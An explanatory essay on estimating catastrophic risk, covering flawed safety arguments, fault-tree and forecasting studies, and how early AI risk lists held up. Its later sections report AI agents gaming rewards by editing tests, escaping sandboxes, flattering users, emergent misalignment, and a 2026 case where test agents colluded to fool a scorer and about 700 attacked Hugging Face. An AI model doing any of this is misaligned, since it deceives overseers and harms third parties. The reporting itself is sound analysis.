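P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Then:

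P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A smaller reported figure would hardly change the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of collider risks below one in 10^40. Putting that number into the formula still gives about one in a million.

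A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety argument that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

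That argument relied partly on the Earth's survival and ignored the survivor bias described earlier. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, which supported the argument's conclusion despite the flaw.

### What if nobody knows the second probability?

The formula requires a value for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this value should be for a collider, yet the answer depends heavily on it. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

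| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The two unknown probabilities also depend on each other, because both depend on what counts as "flawed". If the word includes every misprint, flaws are common but rarely matter, so P(X|not A) should be low. If it covers only errors that hide a real danger, P(X|not A) is high but flaws are rarer. Combining the high rate of flaws from the first definition with the high chance of disaster from the second would exaggerate the risk.

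Where a technology has an accident record, planners can use it to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of an accident if the safety analysis is flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Areva's analysis is seriously flawed, and that if it is, Areva's reactor is no safer than past ones, which had a meltdown rate of one in 2,000 per reactor-year. The overall rate is then about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, instead of one in 1.4 million.

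A collider has no such accident record, but physicists can strengthen the safety case by adding independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments that a black hole made by the collider would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that it would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, so similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have threatened the Earth, which has survived. If that reasoning also failed, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars much faster than astronomers observe. The last two arguments both depend on cosmic rays, so they are not fully independent, but the three together are much stronger than one.

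Critics also complain that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Critics also object that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than reported. It could, but a reported risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall.

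The possibility that an argument is flawed should lower an estimate that disaster is nearly certain, just as it should raise an estimate that disaster is extremely unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the Challenger disaster, and notes that people who warn of an AI catastrophe usually claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Suppose one argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another puts it at one in a million. If each argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is 10%, the first estimate falls to about 81% and the second rises to about 2%.

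## Experiments and scored forecasts: how well people list and weigh dangers

In 1978 the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice that a fault tree has missing branches. The tree was for a car that will not start, a subject most adults know something about.

### The pruned fault tree

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each. One group saw the full diagram, with six named causes and an entry for "all other problems". Another saw it without the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism), and a third saw it without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The experimenters told everyone that the named causes probably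 did not cover every possibility. They later repeated part of the test with professional car mechanics.

Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have added those causes' share to "other". The last row of the table shows how large "other" would then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, first pruned tree (29) | Students, second pruned tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first pruned tree (16) |
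|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% | 11% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition | 14% | removed | 34% | 25% | removed |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | removed | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% | 3% | removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| What "other" should have been | | 47% | 61% | | 44% |

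With the first pruned tree, the students' figure for "other" rose by six percentage points when it should have risen by 39. With the second, it rose by 15 points when it should have risen by 53. The students answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting those causes and scaling up the remaining shares to 100% would have put "other" at 13% on the first pruned tree and 17% on the second.

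The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but even the mechanics gave "other" only half the share it should have had.

These figures measure only how consistent people's estimates were, because nobody checked what actually stops cars from starting. The people who saw the full tree may also have assigned too little to "other", because no tree lists every cause. A second study repeated the result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures were less common overall. A short list of dangers can therefore make the total danger look smaller and distort how people divide it among causes.

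### Why the last entry gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. The first was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second was ambiguity about which category a failure belongs to. Headlights left on overnight, for example, could count as a battery problem or a driver's mistake. The third was credibility, the idea that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Availability was a broad cause of the error, and ambiguity added to it where causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of it, so reminding people that a list is incomplete is unlikely to help much. The 1978 instructions already contained such a reminder.

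*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes another cause. In five studies, people seemed to start by giving every entry on a list equal probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

Starting with equal shares for every entry can explain only part of the car result. On the full tree, each of the seven entries would start at 14%, so "other" and the three causes that pruning removes would start at a combined 57%. On a pruned tree with four entries, "other" has to cover all of those causes but would start at 25%. Even if people never adjusted these starting shares, the total would fall by only 32 points. The students' total fell by 33 points on one pruned tree and 38 on the other, so some of them must also have forgotten the missing causes. The mechanics'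 total fell by 23 points, which equal shares could explain.

Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people judge the description of an event more than the event itself. This would explain the unpacking bias that the organizers of the 2008 Oxford survey warned about. For example, a death "from a car crash, a fall, a fire or any other accident" would seem more likely than a death "from an accident". The bias is stronger when people judge probabilities than frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so asking for probabilities might have produced a larger error.

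In one test, the effect also appeared among experienced planners of searches for missing people. They gave a higher chance that someone had left the search area if they first went through five ways of leaving it. But Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared short and spelled-out descriptions of the same events and did not find the increase that support theory predicts. They were examining whether people already think of a category in terms of its typical members, in which case naming a typical member would add little. Planners therefore cannot rely on a few examples to correct their estimate for a residual category.

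### Weighing the dangers people can name

People also misjudge dangers that are on the list. The same psychologists asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often 41 causes of death occurred. People usually knew which causes were very common and which were very rare, but they made large errors about the causes in between. They put deaths from tornadoes at nearly six times the true number and deaths from diabetes at about a twenty-sixth of it. They thought homicide and strokes killed about the same number of people, when strokes actually killed 11 times as many.

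People's errors in estimating deaths resembled the pattern of newspaper coverage. Two newspapers, in Oregon and Massachusetts, ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the newspapers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.7 with people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues note that coverage may influence what people believe, but editors may also print what readers already consider important.

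People were also far too sure of their answers. When they had to pick the more common of two causes of death and state the odds that they were right, answers given at 100 to 1 were correct only 73% of the time. Even at odds of a million to one or more, only 90% were correct. In another experiment, a 20-minute lecture on probability helped a little, but answers given at 50 to 1 or more were still correct only 83% of the time. Most participants were willing to bet on their stated odds, and they lost money, which the experimenters returned.

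Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were independent, the chance of all seven missing was one in 128. The Rasmussen report on reactor safety set its margins of error using a procedure that produced overconfidence in experiments.

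### Grading the futurists

Car failures and causes of death are familiar, but forecasts of danger often concern technologies that nobody has used. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, asks how past long-range forecasts turned out. He writes that earlier efforts to answer this question had mostly shown how hard futurists are to judge.

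Karnofsky therefore asked the consultancy Arb Research to take the simpler approach of grading predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had predicted technologies somewhat like AI, probably after careful thought. They were also not famous merely for having been right, so choosing them avoided one common way of biasing a sample towards successful forecasts. Arb graded only their nonfiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky took this as a sign that thinking decades ahead is not hopeless.

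The programmer Dan Luu reached a much less favourable verdict. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, he recalls reviewing futurists in 2022, among them Ray Kurzweil, and finding that their predictions and reasoning were generally wrong. The two reviews could both be right because they covered different people.

Reviewers also have to decide how to score vague predictions. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 40 were clearly right, 30 were clearly wrong and 30 were too vague to settle. The success rate is 40% if the reviewer counts the vague ones as failures, 57% if the reviewer leaves them out, and 70% if the reviewer counts them as successes. Luu later reviewed predictions by the AI sceptic Ed Zitron, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu checked this against the company's accounts, which show that revenue grew by 22% in 2025,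 to $201 billion. That seems a fair test, but Zitron's defenders could answer that he didn't specify a measure or a date.

A simple count of successful forecasts also ignores how difficult each one was. A writer who predicted in 1960 that computers would get smaller deserves less credit than one who predicted how people would use them. A good record of predicting inventions does not show that someone can foresee the harm those inventions do. Clarke, for example, could have been right about satellites while knowing nothing about which technologies would poison people.

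### A tournament on catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, avoided some of these problems by collecting numerical forecasts in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, mostly on questions about the next year or two. Participants answered 172 questions, many about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and discussed their answers in four stages.

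The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the distant questions they offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

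*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. Participants wrote afterward that replies could take more than a week and that they hardly knew their teammates, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an atypical sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worried about human extinction.

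The tournament's estimates may depend heavily on how the questions were asked. In a related survey, the public's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, a gap as large as the one between 2% and one in 50 million. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among people who were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the tournament's participants, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

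Forecasters can disagree as much about how dangers rank as about the total risk. The superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord rated engineered pandemics 30 times as great a threat to humanity's future as nuclear war over the next century. Ord's figures also cover disasters that people survive but never recover from, though this hardly explains so large a reversal.

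### The first results

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
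| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters especially, and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

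Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

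### Why a good score says little about rare disasters

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts "no change" scores well in ordinary years but will miss any disaster.

A forecast of a rare event usually has little effect on a forecaster's Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 1%. If the year passes safely, Ana scores 0.000001 and Ben scores 0.0001. On a question about the price of hydrogen, Ana gave 60% to what happened and Ben gave 70%, so they score 0.16 and 0.09. Ben's advantage on hydrogen is about 700 times Ana's advantage on the catastrophe, although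 their catastrophe forecasts differ tenfold. If they repeated those catastrophe forecasts every year, about 330 safe years would have to pass before the evidence favoured Ana's by 20 to 1.

The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 indicators of what would happen in the near term, so short-term questions were of little use for telling which group was right. They disagreed about later steps, such as whether very capable AI would turn against people, and no benchmark result by 2025 could settle that.

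The follow-up found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe, as one would then expect. A planner should not dismiss the experts' 20% because superforecasters have better records elsewhere, or raise it because the experts predicted AI benchmarks better. More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030, but those too will mostly test knowledge of trends.

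### AI forecasts that ran too slow

The tournament's error on AI was not an isolated one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including several of his own:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
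| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
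| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on both tests, but he still greatly underestimated its progress. He explains this partly by the speed-up in 2024, since forecasters who were unsure whether it would last tended to predict a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also says he should have thought about test scores in terms of doublings rather than points gained. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, someone who expects five more points a year predicts 20% two years later, while someone who expects doubling predicts 40%.

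Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, checked its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than they had expected.

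The many misses are also less independent than they look, because anyone who expected AI to return to its slower pace would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. The record is good evidence that forecasters misjudged one acceleration, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate the pace of progress. The hydrogen forecasts are a reason to doubt that they will.

### What late forecasts mean for danger

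A forecast of danger can be out of date by the time it is published. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a panel of experts and skilled forecasters about AI-assisted biological attacks. The resulting 2025 study included questions about a level of biological skill that AI had in effect already reached.

Suppose such a panel estimates that AI with this skill would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1% to 3%, and expects AI to acquire it in five years. A government that trusts the date will plan for about a 5% chance of an epidemic in those five years. If AI already has the skill, the chance is about 14%. The panel could be right about both yearly risks and still leave the government unprepared. Planners should test whether the condition in a conditional forecast has already been met before they use the forecast.

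As with assemblers, the arrival date changes the total risk but not the estimate of how dangerous the technology is once it exists. Suppose an AI capability would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe once it existed. If it arrives early, a planner who was 90% sure that AI would acquire it this century should raise the total risk only from 4.5% to 5%, while a sceptic who gave it a 10% chance should raise the total from 0.5% to 5%. The 5% itself should rise only if the lost years of preparation matter, for example because a vaccine factory that would have cut the risk has not been built yet.

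Most forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The mathematics results came years earlier than forecast, but someone who had moved every predicted consequence of AI forward by the same number of years would have been wrong about jobs. Misuse may come sooner than these economic effects, because companies take years to reorganize their work around a new tool, while a criminal can start using it without having to persuade anyone else.

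## AI dangers: what earlier lists foresaw and what they missed

Researchers have published lists of AI dangers for about a decade, and enough has happened since to check the early ones. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. Three lists published between 2016 and 2021 work best as forecasts, because they describe each danger in enough detail to be proved wrong and predate most of the events that test them.

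### Three lists and what they left out

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which an AI system could cause harm that its designers did not intend. They illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
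- Oversight that costs too much: nobody has time to check whether each thing the robot throws away belonged to someone.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Unfamiliar surroundings: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

They chose problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these led to needless speculation.

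*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, 2018) covered deliberate misuse. It sketched 19 kinds of attack that might be possible within five years: eight on computer systems, five physical and six political. It said these were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and described what to expect if nobody developed adequate defences.

In 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The paper listed 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage, and labelled each "observed" or "anticipated". All four malicious uses, including fraud and help with cyberattacks, were labelled "anticipated", with a note that their likelihood still needed to be assessed.

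Each group limited its scope. Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, security, fairness and economics. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between AI developers. Weidinger and colleagues left out images, voices and anything that required abilities several years away. A planner who relied on one of these lists would have missed the harms it excluded, though it would be unfair to blame the researchers for that. The lists are also not fully independent, since Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both the 2016 and 2018 lists.

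### Why a mention is not enough

Someone who knew nothing about AI could appear to foresee almost every future harm by writing a long enough list of vague entries. If each entry covered a random 5% of the harms that might occur, 20 entries would cover about 64% of them, and 100 would cover more than 99%.

Some entries in real risk lists are too vague for any future event to prove them wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a collection of the risks that developers describe when they publish a model, includes warnings such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

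Two further tests, specificity and weight, distinguish a useful entry from a lucky one. An entry is specific if someone who read it at the time could have put an effective protection in place. Its weight is the importance the group gave it relative to the rest of the list. None of the three groups assigned probabilities, so the weights have to be inferred from labels, examples and the space given to each danger.

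### Reward hacking

Training scores an AI system's results and strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score without doing the job. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, became more complex. They explained that a designer can usually reward only what a sensor or a test can measure, and that a measure that tracks success fairly well may stop doing so once a system tries hard to maximize it. They also pointed out that something physical has to compute the score, and that a capable agent could tamper with it.

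All of this has happened. Coding agents have edited the tests meant to check their programs and have searched for files containing the answers. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR (2026) rates such incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and what it did to avoid detection. The examples include breaking out of the closed environment an agent is supposed to run in.

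This was the best forecast of the three lists, but it did not prevent the harm. Several of its authors went on to lead work at the companies that build these systems, and Amodei now runs one of them, Anthropic, so the warning was not ignored the way factory owners ignored warnings about asbestos. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested remedies such as combining several rewards, isolating the agent from its scoring mechanism, and planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch cheating. But it also said that a full solution seemed very difficult, and a correct forecast is less useful when nobody knows how to fix the problem it describes.

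### Impersonation and automated hacking

Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to imitate people's voices with speech synthesis, and perhaps eventually to pose as someone else in a video call. In March 2019, about a year later, fraudsters used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

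The forecast was right about the harm, the mechanism and the timing, and it was specific enough to act on. A finance department that read it in 2018 could have made staff confirm large payments by calling a known number, which costs almost nothing. It is harder to judge whether the forecast gave this harm the right weight. Automated deception of this kind was only one of the 19 entries, but it came first, and personalized scam messages were a recurring example. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of recorded AI incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

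"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was also right about automated hacking, but too early. It predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them, and cited a survey of a security conference in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. The paper's five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, but the first well-documented large case came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The research group Epoch AI judged that the model's improvement at exploiting flaws was real, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at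 finding them.

The mechanism also differed from the one Brundage and colleagues described in most detail. Their fictional example was an improved form of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. The systems that eventually did the hacking were general language models that read and write code. The difference mattered less than it might have, because defending against either involves much the same work of finding flaws before attackers do and fixing them quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, a kind of controlled access that Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying eight years earlier.

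Public records still contain little sign of automated hacking. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, most malicious incidents in recent years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. Automated attacks may be rare, or victims may just be unable to tell whether a person or a machine broke in, a difficulty Brundage and colleagues had warned of.

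### Fakes that did less than people feared

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no surge in machine-written propaganda followed.

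The harm feared from GPT-2 did not appear after its full release. The best evidence that the early fears about recombinant DNA were mistaken is of the same kind: the harm did not appear after the precautions ended. The forecast was a false alarm for GPT-2, but for language models in general it was premature. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes several magazines that closed submissions because poor machine-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. Delaying GPT-2's release did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that better ones soon replaced.

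The forecast was weak in assuming that propagandists would have a motive to use the technology. Weidinger and colleagues recount how a student used GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a popular technology site. Few readers noticed that a machine had written it, so the text was good enough to fool people. But Weidinger and colleagues noted that hiring human writers might be cheaper, and that it was unclear whether propagandists had any reason to switch. They called disinformation an anticipated risk, which was better calibrated than OpenAI's forecast.

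Much the same happened with deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, in the elections of 2024. Brundage and colleagues had listed fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks as a danger. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Rao and colleagues mention a video that falsely showed an American congressman promising military support to a Taiwanese party. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

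Technology companies had signed an agreement against election deepfakes in February 2024, so prevention may explain part of the result, but probably not most of it, because anyone could ignore the agreement and make fakes with free software. The better explanation is that voters already had plenty of false claims to choose from, so a more realistic one added little.

Deepfakes did serious harm elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that most of the malicious incidents causing psychological harm involved sexual images made of a person without their knowledge. None of the 19 kinds of attack on the 2018 list concerned sexual images of private people, although fake sexual videos of actresses had been spreading online since late 2017. The list was organized around the security of computers, bodies and political systems, and harm to one person's dignity fitted none of these well.

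### Dependence, delusions and suicide

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT. Both families sued. That year doctors and journalists also reported on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. Many of them would have been unwell or lonely anyway, so these figures do not measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

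Weidinger and colleagues came close to foreseeing this danger. Their short entry on people who treat chatbots as human includes a fictional exchange in which a user feels anxious and sad and wants a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot says it is a fully qualified therapist. But their example of psychological harm was "disappointment". They mentioned addictive products only in passing, in an entry about chatbots that draw private information out of their users.

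The earlier lists mentioned the harm but underestimated its severity. They warned of disappointment, which would not have led anyone to set up a crisis service. The entry on treating chatbots as human might also have led a company to choose the wrong protection, such as reminding users that the chatbot is a machine. The same entry cites research showing that people respond socially to humanlike chatbots even when they know the chatbots are machines.

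The entry also described the mechanism incompletely. It warned that users would overestimate a chatbot's competence, but in many of the reported cases the trouble was that the chatbot kept agreeing with them. Companies trained their models partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that flatter them or confirm what they believe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Flattery learned this way is a form of reward hacking. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used the question "does the user seem happy?" as an example of an easy measure that does not quite match what a designer wants. The explanation was therefore split between the 2016 and 2021 lists, which were written by different people interested in different problems.

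Other people had described the danger more plainly. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even brief use of a simple program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard asked in an article whether the new chatbots would produce delusions in people prone to psychosis, about two years before the main wave of reports. So the harm was not a surprise in the sense used here. A planner would have learned more about it from Østergaard's article than from a long list by AI researchers.

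### A result that researchers did not expect

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. When the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security class, the effect disappeared. They used the term "emergent misalignment" to mean that training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that they found the effect by accident.

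After a discovery, many people claim that they had expected it. Betley and colleagues guarded against this before publishing by giving other researchers a list that mixed the real experimental results with plausible alternatives, and asking how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. Probabilities would have been more informative than ratings of surprise, but few fields have recorded even this much about what their experts expected.

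Some entries in the earlier lists loosely resemble emergent misalignment. Amodei and colleagues worried about systems that behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and Brundage and colleagues about attackers who corrupt a model's training data. Neither concern would have led anyone to test whether training a model to write bad code changes its answers about politics.

Later work has made the finding both broader and less dramatic. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on nothing malicious, only on unusual preferences about aesthetics or bodily waste. Among their coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% counted as misaligned, respectively. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers scored the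 same answers with a different judge or threshold. That work also showed that the rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces the effect to a pattern inside the model that corresponds to a badly behaved character and can be strengthened by training on wrong answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against explanations that treat the model like a person and recommends studying how similar the training data are to what the model already represents.

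Emergent misalignment is an unexpected mechanism that has not yet led to any known disaster. Companies can guard against it without a settled theory of why it happens. If they test a retrained model on a wide range of questions, and not just on the task it was retrained for, they have a good chance of noticing the change, and a little further training on harmless examples can reverse it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

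In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organization, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives roughly this sequence:

1. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had tasks that were impossible by mistake.
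2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of the others.
3. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
4. Within hours they had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and began looking for ways to fool it.
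5. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

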